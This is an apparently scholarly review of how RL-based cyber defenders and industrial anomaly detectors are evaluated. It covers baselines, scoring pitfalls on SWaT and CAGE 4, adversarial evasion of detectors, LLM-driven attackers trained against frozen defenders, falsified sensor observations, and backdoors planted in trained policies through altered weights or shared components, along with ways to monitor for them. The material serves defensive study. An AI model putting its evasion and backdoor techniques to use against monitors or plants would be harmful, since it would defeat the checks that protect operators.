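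One example of gains misattributed to learning comes from malware. An agent edits a record of a malicious program's behaviour until a detector classifies the program as harmless. Trained agents could do well at this, but agents that chose edits at random also did well, because the designers had supplied such effective edits that much of the success needed no learning. Six of the 15 papers with a clear case of this pitfall acknowledged the problem but didn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of the designers' choices.

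### Testing whether a simple rule would do as well

Any team can easily compare a trained agent with three baselines. An agent that does nothing shows how much damage there is to prevent. An agent that picks random actions shows how much the available actions achieve without a strategy for choosing them. The most useful baseline is a competent rule, hand-written by someone who is trying to make it beat the trained agent.

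McFadden and colleagues advise giving every method the same information and the same actions, which is easy to get wrong. For example, the rule that Rice and colleagues let override KEEP could read the simulator's own record of which machines were infected, which no real defender has. When the rule waited for idle agents, the score was still 5.5 points below KEEP's, with a 95 per cent interval from 21.3 points worse to 10.1 better. This result provides little evidence about whether a rule working from ordinary alerts could replace KEEP.

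The interval also shows why "no significant difference" isn't enough. Before the test, the team should decide how much performance it would give up for a defender that an engineer can read. A rule with this interval passes if the team would give up 25 points, but not if it would give up only 10, in which case the team needs more episodes or a better rule.

Singh and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They replaced H-MARL Expert's one-sentence rule for choosing between recovery and investigation with a trained neural network and kept the rest of the design the same. The score fell from −129.53 to −181.62. When they added a third option, blocking traffic between zones, the learned choice did better than the rule, and the version with the rule became unstable. But in that test the rule chose at random between investigating and controlling traffic, so the result is weak evidence against rules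 in general. The competition is stronger evidence in their favour, since hand-written rules took the first four places.

### Scoring agents that run power grids

Physical control has its own shared tests, and some of the best developed are for power grids. The French grid operator RTE created the Grid2Op simulator, on which the competition series Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is based. The agent has to keep power lines from overloading. It can reconnect equipment inside substations, switch lines on or off and, in some tasks, change how much power the generators produce. An overloaded line eventually disconnects and its power flows through other lines, which may then overload too. The episode ends if this leads to a blackout.

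The basic measure is how long the agent avoids a blackout. L2RPN also counts operating costs, such as energy lost in the lines and payments to generators. Since 2020 the competition has used a scale on which doing nothing scores zero, so any positive score is better than doing nothing. CAGE 4 scores have no such reference point, so a score of −193.68 is hard to interpret without knowing that doing nothing would score −6,593.

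According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, the Grid2Op tasks range from a toy grid with five substations to a full-sized one with 118. Each time step is five minutes, and some tasks include planned maintenance or an opponent that attacks the grid. The number of possible actions grows quickly with the size of the grid. Ten pieces of equipment can be divided between a substation's two internal connection points (busbars) in $2^{9} = 512$ ways, and two such substations have about 262,000 combinations.

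The grid equivalent of a good hand-written rule is a greedy search. Whenever a line is close to its limit, the program simulates each single action and takes the one that relieves the line most. An optimiser can go further and calculate the cheapest change in generation that keeps every line within its limit. DRL is only worth using if it beats both. It might do so by preparing hours ahead for the evening peak, which a search that looks one step ahead can't do.

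The winner of the 2022 competition used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network suggests promising actions and a search simulates their consequences. This win is good evidence for combining learning with planning, but much weaker evidence for a neural network acting alone.

*RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with major grid operators, is meant to make such comparisons easier. It gives every algorithm the same tasks, rewards, observations and actions, and tests popular DRL methods on them. The paper describes more realistic grid simulators as a necessary step before deployment. A high score on any of these tests therefore shows that an agent can manage a grid simulated in Grid2Op, but not that it can manage a national grid.

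### Reading a reported score

The audit ends with a list of what researchers should disclose when they publish a CAGE 4 score. The questions below extend that list to other tests. Most of the examples come from published tables that Rice and colleagues examined.

| Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Which trained weights produced the score? | One study retrained KEEP and got −202.34. That is within the range of scores that the original agent produces by chance. |
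| How many times did the team train the agent, and how did it choose the one it reports? | The best of several runs is partly lucky, and its average will probably fall in a new test. |
| What does the ± measure? | For KEEP, it was 1.42 in a table that measured the spread between whole test runs. Between single episodes, the audit found about 61. |
| Did every agent face the same task? | A system called HC-MARL used seven defending agents, while the agents beside it in the table used five. |
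| Is the baseline the strongest version? | The same table lists H-MARL at −181.62, the variant with the learned choice. H-MARL Expert's −129.53 beats both versions of the new system. |
| Which attackers, faults or weather did the agent face? | Three of the five tables rank defenders against the standard attacker alone. |
| Do the action counts cover commands sent or commands carried out? | A supervisor that sent 402 *Restore* commands per episode got about 74 of them carried out. |
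| What do doing nothing and a good rule score? | Without them, a reader can't tell a hard task from a weak agent. |

A score that fails one of these questions may still be correct. It just can't support a ranking.

### What an average score cannot show

Two defenders can have almost the same average score even when an office manager would strongly prefer one of them. Singh and colleagues trained two such defenders, which averaged −180 and −181.62. The first used a single neural network for every decision, and it restored or cleaned 28 healthy machines and 10 infected ones per episode. The second, the version of H-MARL with the learned choice, restored or cleaned fewer than four healthy machines and about six infected ones. The attacker disrupted the critical service 1.54 times per episode against the first defender and 1.14 times against the second.

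Counting an agent's actions helps, but the counts can mislead. Kiely and colleagues said the winner of the second CAGE Challenge relied on inspecting machines and removing the attacker, and called this highly effective. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, recorded the true state of each machine before and after every action. *Remove* made up about 56 per cent of the winner's actions, but fewer than 1 per cent of those targeted a machine where it could work. The simulator doesn't penalise a useless *Remove*, so training didn't discourage it. They also found that 65 to 70 per cent of the *Restore* actions by the winner and another leading entry were used on machines where *Remove* would have been enough.

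An average also covers only the conditions tested. The same winner contained two specialists, one for each active attacker, and a hand-written rule for identifying the attacker. King and colleagues slowed the attackers by making them skip about half their turns at random. The rule then mistook the slower version of one attacker for the other and selected the wrong specialist. In the worst case, the winner's losses rose about twentyfold, even though slower attackers should have been easier to defend against.

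## Judging a neural network that detects attacks and faults

Average scores can be misleading for detectors too, especially because attacks are rare. A detector that classifies 99.9 per cent of events correctly can still be wrong in nearly all of its alerts.

### How a deep detector raises an alert

The water tank's detector forecasts the next readings and compares them with the real ones. The other common design, the autoencoder, compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. When trained on normal data, it learns the regularities in that data, so it reconstructs normal inputs well and unusual ones badly.

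On an office network, the input is usually a flow, a record of one connection's duration, packet counts, byte counts and similar features. Suppose a detector uses only bytes sent and bytes received, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and the two are about equal in normal traffic. A middle layer with a single unit can then store any normal flow as one number. If the input is (0.4, 0.4), the network returns (0.4, 0.4) and the error is zero. An upload of stolen files might be (0.9, 0.1). The closest flow the network can produce is (0.5, 0.5), so the mean squared error is $(0.4^2 + 0.4^2)/2 = 0.16$. If the threshold is 0.05, the detector raises an alert.

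This example doesn't need a neural network. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method more than a century old, finds the line or flat surface that best fits the normal data and measures how far each new point lies from it. A deep autoencoder can also fit curved surfaces, which helps only if the normal data lie near one.

Plant detectors work the same way but take more inputs. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested an autoencoder built from a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network. The autoencoder reconstructs 30-second windows of readings from SWaT, the water plant described earlier.

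The threshold determines how many alerts people see. If it is set at the 99th percentile of errors during normal operation, a detector that scores the plant once a second will be in alarm for about 864 seconds on a day with no attacks or faults.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them malicious. The detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. That gives about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are right, called precision, is

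$$\frac{10 \times 0.99}{10 \times 0.99 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001} \approx 1\%$$

Even if the detector caught every attack, precision would stay at about 1 per cent. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 9 per cent, and for half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. An alert with a 1 per cent chance of being right doesn't justify even isolating the laptop in the earlier example, where the $D/L$ threshold was 4 per cent.

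When attacks are rare, a detector can miss them all and still have high accuracy, the share of events classified correctly. On this network, a detector that never raises an alert is 99.999 per cent accurate. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tested a random forest, a method in which many decision trees vote. The model was 99.98 per cent accurate but caught no ARP spoofing, an attack in which one machine impersonates another on the local network. The dataset had only six examples of this attack.

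Benchmarks also overstate precision because they contain so many attacks. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) tested a recurrent network on sequences from SWaT, 45 per cent of which were anomalous. The network detected 13,387 of the 13,495 anomalous sequences and raised 342 false alarms on 16,496 normal ones, so 97.5 per cent of its alerts were correct. If only one sequence in a thousand were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, about 5 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

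Most papers report F1, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of attacks caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The recurrent network's F1 was 0.983. F1 depends on how common attacks are, because precision does, so a plant manager can't assume that a network will match its benchmark F1 at the plant.

### The SWaT recordings

SWaT's six stages take in raw water, dose it with chemicals, filter it through fine membranes, remove chlorine with ultraviolet light, purify it by reverse osmosis and store it for distribution. For *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) recorded the plant's 51 sensors and actuators every second for 11 days, starting in December 2015. The plant ran normally for seven days, and the researchers attacked it during the other four. They count 36 attacks, 26 of which each targeted a single point,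 such as one sensor. The official dataset page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41.

In one attack, the researchers turned off the first tank's pump and held its level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes, aiming to make the tank overflow. The readings then took nearly two hours to settle. The log lists a start and end time for each attack, so if a detector stays in alarm while the plant recovers, that can be counted as a false alarm.

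The normal data also have quirks. The plant started with empty tanks and took five to six hours to reach its usual levels. The first version of the file includes 30 minutes in which staff were draining the first tank, so the tank's level changes while the meters show no flow in or out. A detector trained on that version learns to accept a pattern that a forged level reading could also produce. iTrust released a corrected file in 2018.

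Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues compared 11 detectors on SWaT, all trained only on normal data. These are five of them:

| Detector | How it scores a reading | F1 | Attack samples missed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 seconds | 0.881 | 20% | 140 s |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated the reading is compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 37 s |
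| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error for one second | 0.867 | 20% | 117 s |
| PCA | Distance from a flat surface | 0.813 | 31% | 1.5 s |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 4.5 s |

Other papers report much higher scores. The review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) lists two detectors with an F1 above 0.97 on SWaT. A reader needs to know how the researchers counted detections before concluding that these detectors are better.

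### Point adjustment

Many studies use point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. They do so because one alert may be enough for a timely reaction, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains.

Suppose an attack lasts from step 4 to step 8, and the detector flags steps 2 and 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
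|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| Flagged by the detector | | ● | | | | ● | | | | |
| Flagged after adjustment | | ● | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |

Before adjustment, one of the two flags is right and the detector finds one of the five attack steps. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.29. After adjustment, five of six flags are right and recall is 1, so F1 rises to 0.91.

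Point adjustment inflates scores more when attacks are longer. Suppose a detector flags each second at random with a probability of 1 per cent. It has a $1 - 0.99^{600}$, or 99.8 per cent, chance of flagging at least one second of a ten-minute attack, and if it does, point adjustment credits it with detecting all 600 seconds. If such attacks fill 12 per cent of the recording, roughly the share in SWaT's attack data, the detector's F1 score is about 0.96.

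Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, got almost the same result on SWaT itself. Random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it, and a detector that flagged every second would get about the same 0.216. Without point adjustment, an untrained neural network scored 0.789, close to the 0.81 of the best trained deep model. Many of SWaT's attacks probably push the readings so far from normal that almost any measure of distance will detect them.

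Researchers have since proposed stricter scores. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with random detectors on six benchmarks, though not on SWaT. On the main benchmark of 250 recordings, a single random run reached 90 per cent of the best real detector's score on at most 11 per cent of recordings. Under affiliation F1, which gives credit for alerts near an attack, the best of three random runs reached that level on about a quarter of recordings, and the best of 41 did so on 98 per cent. Under scores based on the area under the precision-recall curve, the best of 41 reached it on only 8 per cent. Lyu therefore recommends the precision-recall scores and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they tried.

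Counting detected attacks instead of moments can also mislead, because a detector that never stops alarming catches every attack. Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, tested a detector whose alarms overlapped 96 per cent of attacks. Its longest alarm lasted 3.8 hours. When each alarm could count for only one attack, the detection rate fell to 12 per cent. That rule is deliberately strict, but an operator would learn little from such a long alarm about what was happening during it.

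### Flawed datasets and leakage

Network datasets have had more basic flaws. KDD Cup 99 contains redundant records and labelling errors that inflate detection rates, according to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026). Researchers have also found errors in CICIDS2017, a newer benchmark.

Even a sound dataset can give inflated results if information from the test data leaks into training. *From Flows to Words* (2025) warns against shuffling flows at random across sessions or machines. One port scan can produce a thousand nearly identical flows. If 700 of them go into training and 300 into the test, the detector only has to recognise a scan it has already seen. Splitting by time, session or machine avoids this. The same problem affects Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues' results for every detector in the table except the LSTM autoencoder,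 because the researchers split SWaT's individual seconds at random and neighbouring seconds are almost identical.

Removing duplicates from a benchmark does not ensure that a detector will work on another network. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.97 for a random forest on a benchmark without exact duplicates. On a laboratory network, the forest raised hardly any alerts, and Suricata, a tool that matches traffic against written rules, did most of the detecting. One warning sign was the forest's use of "time to live", a counter that drops by one at each router a packet passes through. If the attackers in a dataset are always the same number of routers away, a detector can learn that distance instead of what an attack looks like.

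Separate recordings of normal operation and attacks create a similar shortcut. Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang studied this on ProvICS, a testbed that combines real control equipment with a simulated chemical reactor. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attack window gets a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Detectors using network and computer data distinguished the two recordings with an AUC of at least 0.94 before any labelled attack had begun.

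The researchers then compared attack windows with quiet windows from the same recording. The AUC for the combined network and computer data fell by up to 0.54. The AUC for the physical sensors, which had looked weaker, fell by only 0.15 to 0.18, making them the best single source. Some of the drop may be because the task is harder, since the quiet windows can contain after-effects of attacks. On HAI, another industrial dataset, the differences were much smaller and sometimes went the other way, so the size of the problem has to be measured for each dataset.

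### After the plant or the software changes

A detector learns what is normal during training, but maintenance can suddenly change it. Suppose the tank's old valve raised the level by 4 cm a minute and its replacement raises it by 5 cm. A detector trained on the old valve will underestimate the rise by 1 cm a minute while the new valve is open. If its threshold is below that, it will raise a false alarm each time the tank fills. A software update can also cause false alarms on an office network by making every laptop contact a new server. SWaT's main recordings can't show how well detectors handle some of these changes, because Goh and colleagues assumed that the controllers' built-in software would stay the same.

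Tests of a detector before and after a known change are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, who set an alarm threshold that 1.4 per cent of normal training windows exceeded. On the later recording, the detector that combined all the data sources was in alarm for 93 to 95 per cent of the windows without a labelled attack. The plant's physical conditions differed between the recordings, which may explain some of these alarms, but the researchers could not isolate the cause and do not call it drift.

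Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy, but those data may contain an unnoticed attack. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues simulated this by adding attack samples equal to 1 per cent of the normal training data, which would be about 1.7 hours in a week of records. The LSTM autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.881 to 0.440. The F1 of a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples fell from 0.848 to 0.335, because an attack looks normal to it when the training data contain a similar one. PCA's F1 never fell by more than 0.045, even with ten times as much contamination.

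These drops probably overstate the danger from an unfamiliar attack, because the added seconds came from the same attacks as the test seconds. They are a reasonable indication of the danger from an attacker who repeats the same attack. A team can reduce the risk by running the old detector on the new training data and investigating its alerts before retraining.

### Altering inputs to avoid detection

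An attacker can also leave the training data alone and disguise the attack itself. A standard test is the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every input $x$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the detector's error $L$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 cut the random forest's accuracy from 99.98 to 27 per cent. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for local patterns in its input, kept an accuracy of 96 per cent.

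To compute the gradient, an attacker needs the detector's weights or a good imitation of the detector. A random forest has no gradient, so the attacker must find the changes another way, such as by computing them for a neural network trained on the same task. The attacker must then produce real traffic that matches the altered numbers. Adding or delaying packets is easy, but the number of packets must be whole, and extra packets also change the byte count and the duration. A fall to 27 per cent on altered records may therefore exaggerate what an attacker could achieve on a live network.

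Attackers also face physical constraints in a plant, and Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues describe two studies of these from 2020. Zizzo and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only some of the variables can still manipulate recurrent detectors. Erba and colleagues showed that realistic false readings have to obey the physics of the process, which makes the attacker's task quite different from altering an image.

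Suppose an attacker can forge the tank's level reading but not its inflow meter, and wants the tank to overflow. The true level is rising 5 cm a minute. If the forged reading stays flat, the detector raises an alert, as in the earlier example. If the forged reading also rises 5 cm a minute, the detector raises no alert, but the PLC shuts the valve in time. So the attacker reports a rise of 4.5 cm a minute. A detector that forecasts one minute ahead from the last reported level, and allows an error of 1 cm, raises no alert. After 20 minutes the reported level is 10 cm too low. If the PLC is set to close the valve when the level is 8 cm below the rim, the tank overflows.

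The physics slowed this attack but didn't prevent it. The attacker needed to alter one sensor's messages and know roughly how much error the detector allows, but didn't need to know its weights. A check over a longer period would catch the false readings, because the inflow over those 20 minutes implies a rise of 100 cm and the sensor reported only 90 cm. To get past that check, the attacker would also have to forge the inflow meter's readings.

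### Deep detectors compared with simple ones

Several recent comparisons favour simple methods. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) averaged six scores over five datasets, including SWaT. PCA averaged 44.3, while 12 detectors trained only on normal data, mostly deep models, averaged 39.3. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that a statistical detector with an explicit formula for its score reached an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT and beat TranAD, a deep model, although TranAD had slightly higher recall. For network flows, *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection* notes that methods based on decision trees consistently lead the standard benchmarks.

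In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, a plain LSTM averaged 47.1, ahead of PCA and every other detector trained without labelled attacks. This is evidence against elaborate designs more than against neural networks. Training on labelled attacks helped more than the choice of detector type or how elaborate it was. A small recurrent network trained on them averaged 54.7. However, its main version also uses data from after each moment it judges, so it suits a review of past records better than a live alarm. Few plants have recordings of attacks to train on, but many have records of past faults.

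On SWaT, the LSTM autoencoder missed 20 per cent of attack samples and PCA missed 31 per cent, a difference that could matter to a plant. But Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues didn't compare the two on equal terms. They tried 216 configurations of the LSTM autoencoder and tuned PCA much less, and they scored the LSTM autoencoder on 30-second windows and PCA on single seconds. The random split, however, may have favoured PCA. The local outlier factor, another method that isn't a neural network, came within 0.005 of the LSTM autoencoder's F1, but lost most of its performance when the training data were contaminated.

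*From Flows to Words* finds that deep models can match or beat decision trees on some network-flow benchmarks if they are given rich features and data on how a session develops over time. Deep models also take more computing to train and run.

PCA trains in seconds, so a plant can easily test it alongside any deep detector. The fairest test runs both on data the plant recorded after the training period, including staged faults and attacks, with thresholds set so that both give the same number of false alerts a day. If operators can investigate five alerts a day, the better detector is the one that finds more of the staged events within those five.

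## Testing against attackers who adapt

Staged attacks test a component only against attacks the testers thought of. A capable attacker studies the component and looks for situations it handles badly. How much harm this can do depends on what the attacker can access.

Most intruders can act only in the agent's environment. On the office network, they choose which machines to take over and when, but the defender still receives genuine alerts. An attacker with access to the sensors or the monitoring system can also falsify the agent's observations, for example by forging the tank's level reading. Someone with access to the training software or the finished weights can plant a hidden weakness before the owner installs the agent. A defence against one kind of access may not work against another. For example, authenticating the sensor's messages stops forged readings but doesn't help if the policy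 is compromised.

### Attackers trained against a fixed defender

Engineers can look for weaknesses in a trained defender by training an attacker against it. They freeze the defender's weights so that the attacker can treat the defender as part of the network, then reward the attacker for doing damage. The result is an adversarial policy, which exploits the weaknesses of that particular defender.

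Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, built such an attacker from language models. One model summarises the log of an earlier attack, a planner with 7 billion parameters proposes a strategy, and a third model turns the strategy into a program that directs the whole attack. Only the planner is trained. It proposes eight strategies at a time, the simulator runs each one, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. Strategies earn points for successes such as gaining root access and disrupting services, and lose points for failed actions.

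The researchers trained a separate planner against each of five defenders, four in CAGE 4 and one in CyberWheel. For comparison, they trained an ordinary PPO attacker against each defender. The table gives the defenders' average scores, so a lower score means a more successful attack.

| Defender | Standard attacker | PPO attacker | Trident | Change under Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202.34 | −311.11 | −2,083.68 | 930% worse |
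| H-MARL 3 | −132.63 | −271.88 | −849.85 | 541% worse |
| H-MARL 4 | −940.87 | −314.52 | −2,241.72 | 138% worse |
| MARL, five agents that learn separately | −171.09 | −262.13 | −1,716.73 | 903% worse |
| CyberWheel's PPO defender | 4,574.59 | −66.35 | 35.70 | 99% lower |

The four CAGE 4 figures average 628 per cent. A score can get worse by more than 100 per cent because it is a sum of penalties. For KEEP, the calculation is

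$$\frac{2{,}083.68 - 202.34}{202.34} = 9.30$$

so its losses grew by 930 per cent, to 10.3 times their original size. The percentage depends heavily on the starting score. H-MARL 4 lost another 1,301 points and H-MARL 3 only 717, yet H-MARL 3 has the much larger percentage because it started with far smaller losses.

CyberWheel's scores are positive, so the 99 per cent figure there means that the defender lost almost all of its reward. The defender earns reward when the attacker wastes effort on decoys, and Trident's programs learned to abandon a target after repeated failures, which are a sign of a decoy. Some of the reward was therefore lost because the attacker avoided decoys, not because it damaged servers.

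The CAGE 4 results are similarly complicated because the score includes penalties for the defender's own *Restore* commands. H-MARL 3 scored −850, almost the same as the −843 that H-MARL Expert scored against the attacker whose probabilities Rice and colleagues set by hand. The results therefore don't show that a language model is always needed to find such weaknesses.

An attacker on a real network would find this kind of training difficult. Each CAGE 4 planner learned from 2,400 practice attacks against a defender that never changed, and the simulator reset the network after each attack. A real intruder would need a copy of the defender and a good simulation of the network, or would have to practise on the live network and risk discovery. If the defender's weights are published, the intruder can get the copy from them, which is a reason for an organisation not to deploy a public defender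 unchanged.

In other ways, the test understates what an attacker could do. Trident's programs in CAGE 4 could change only how the simulator's built-in attacker interprets what it finds, picks targets and chooses among its existing actions, so they couldn't invent a new exploit. All the defenders had also trained against scripted attackers or came from projects that used them, so the results are stronger evidence against that way of training than against learned defence in general.

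Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) reached a similar result with a different design in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*. They paired a language model, which sets a goal at least every 20 steps, with a PPO network that picks each action. Their attacker took over at least one machine in all 200 test episodes against H-MARL Expert, while the best of 14 language models acting alone did so in 30 per cent of episodes. This measure favours the attacker, because a single takeover in 500 steps counts as success even if the defender restores the machine straight away. The researchers also give no figure for the standard scripted attacker, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from adapting.

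### Falsified observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, extended the Markov decision process to cover an attacker who alters what the agent observes. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is the tuple $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$. The new part is $B(s)$, the set of observations that the attacker may present when the true state is $s$. At each step the attacker picks a false state $\hat{s}$ from this set, the agent acts on $\hat{s}$, and the plant responds according to the true state. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the expected return under the most damaging choices satisfies

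$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The attacker knows both the true state and the policy, and picks the observation that does the most harm. An ordinary partially observable process can't represent this attacker because it assigns fixed probabilities to observations.

The water tank's level rises 5 cm a minute when the valve is open and the pump is off. A controller that acts once a minute can safely leave the valve open if the water is at least 5 cm below the rim. Let $B(s)$ contain every reading within 2 cm of the true level. When the water is 4 cm below the rim, the attacker can report 6 cm, so the valve stays open and the tank overflows. A controller that leaves the valve open only when the reading is at least 7 cm can withstand every attack within that bound, but it has to keep the water 2 cm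 lower even when nobody attacks.

The guarantee holds only while the error stays within the bound. In the earlier attack on the tank's detector, the forged level fell behind the true one by another 0.5 cm each minute. After four minutes the error exceeds the 2 cm bound, and the 7 cm rule no longer guarantees anything.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues showed that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every state, because doing better from one starting state can require doing worse from another. They also showed that a policy may need to act at random to do well. In their three-state example, the attacker reports state 1 as state 2 and state 2 as state 1. The policy that would be best without the attacker earns nothing, while one that acts at random still earns some reward because its actions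 don't depend on the reports.

An agent that remembers past observations may notice a suspicious pattern, but memory doesn't remove this problem. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proves that some SA-MDPs have no policy that is best from every starting state, even when the agent remembers everything. A best policy does exist if the probabilities of the starting states are known. The researchers give the first algorithm for approximating it and test it on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead. A claim that a tank controller is robust should therefore include how full the tank was at the start.

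### What an attacker on a plant needs to know

The most direct attacks use the gradient of the controller's neural network, as they do when evading detectors. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trains a DQN-type controller for grid voltage using such attacks, which can change any input by at most 0.1.

Keeping the controller's weights secret makes such attacks harder but offers less protection than it might seem to. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes work by Fan and colleagues in which attacks designed for one reinforcement learning algorithm also worked on others. For robots, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) presents an attack that can be prepared using only recordings of the task being done safely, which can come from a different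 controller. The attacker trains a stand-in for the controller on these recordings and plans the attack against it. While the robot is running, the attacker must still be able to read and change the observations on their way to the controller.

The attacker may also have to get past checks on whether the readings make sense together. Power grids have had such checks for decades. A state estimator calculates the most likely voltages and power flows from many meter readings, and operators distrust readings that don't fit the estimate. In a simplified linear model, the readings are $z = Hx$, where $x$ is the grid's state and $H$ describes how each meter responds to it. If an attacker adds false data of the form $Hc$, the readings become

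$$z + Hc = H(x + c)$$

A grid that was actually in state $x + c$ would produce exactly these readings, so they look consistent even though the estimate is wrong by $c$. For example, if two meters at opposite ends of a line both read 50 megawatts, changing only one to 60 creates a mismatch, but changing both to 60 doesn't (ignoring losses in the line).

Falsifying meter readings without being detected used to require detailed knowledge of the grid and control of the right meters. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes a neural network that learns the physical relationships from past readings and changes readings only from the meters the attacker controls. The study tested it against ten machine-learning detectors as well as conventional checks. On a measure that combines staying hidden with distorting the estimate of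 the grid's state, it averaged 18.69 per cent, compared with 5.61 per cent for the next best attack, though these percentages aren't success rates. The attack targeted the state estimator, not a DRL controller, but a controller that takes the estimate as its input would act on the false state.

A plant owner should therefore include combinations of readings in $B(s)$. A test that adds independent noise to each sensor mostly produces inconsistent readings, which are the easiest to detect.

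### Backdoors in trained policies

A policy with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations. *PolicyGuard* (2026) defines it as

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if the trigger is present} \\ \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{win}}$ is a well-trained policy and $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ is one that makes the agent lose. A defender with a backdoor might protect the office network well in every test, then leave the critical server alone whenever two harmless-looking alerts arrive together. Average scores won't reveal this if the test episodes never contain that pair of alerts.

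Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent with less access than control of the training process, which most research had assumed. One of their two backdoors enters through a shared software component that developers use in training, so it returns if they retrain the agent from scratch with the same component. For the other, the attacker alters the weights of a finished agent, without access to its training or data, and could then offer the altered copy for download.

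The researchers tested both on six Atari games. Agents with altered weights kept between 85 and 100 per cent of their normal score without the trigger, and took the attacker's chosen action at least 99 per cent of the time with it. Two leading defences failed against this backdoor. After one of them was applied, an agent with an older backdoor averaged 330 points in Breakout, while one with the new backdoor averaged 5. In these games the trigger is a patch of pixels. On a network, the attacker would also have to produce the trigger through real traffic or alerts, which may be harder.

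Both this work and one of the main attempts at detection come from the Alan Turing Institute, which leads research on the security of learned defenders for Britain's military programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD). In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) began with an existing defence that removes anything unlike normal data from each observation. In Breakout, it removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen, but it failed when the trigger was a missing tile, because missing tiles are a normal part of the game.

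They then tried to detect the trigger from activity inside the neural network. Their test agent had to cross a small grid without stepping in lava, and its backdoor made it walk into the lava when the lava squares formed a cross. The researchers recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without a trigger and worked out a normal range for each neuron. They flagged an episode as suspicious if too many neurons went outside their ranges. The best version of this method caught 92 per cent of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of those without one.

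The result is promising for a method that needs so little computation, but it probably overstates what an owner could achieve. The researchers tried nine sets of ranges with 80 alarm thresholds each and reported the best combination. They needed episodes containing the trigger to identify it, and an owner who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have those. Most alarms would also be false, as with other detectors of rare events. If one episode in 10,000 contains a trigger, only about 0.3 per cent of the alarms will be real. An attacker who knows about the monitoring might also be able to train a backdoor that keeps the neurons within their normal ranges, which the study didn't test.

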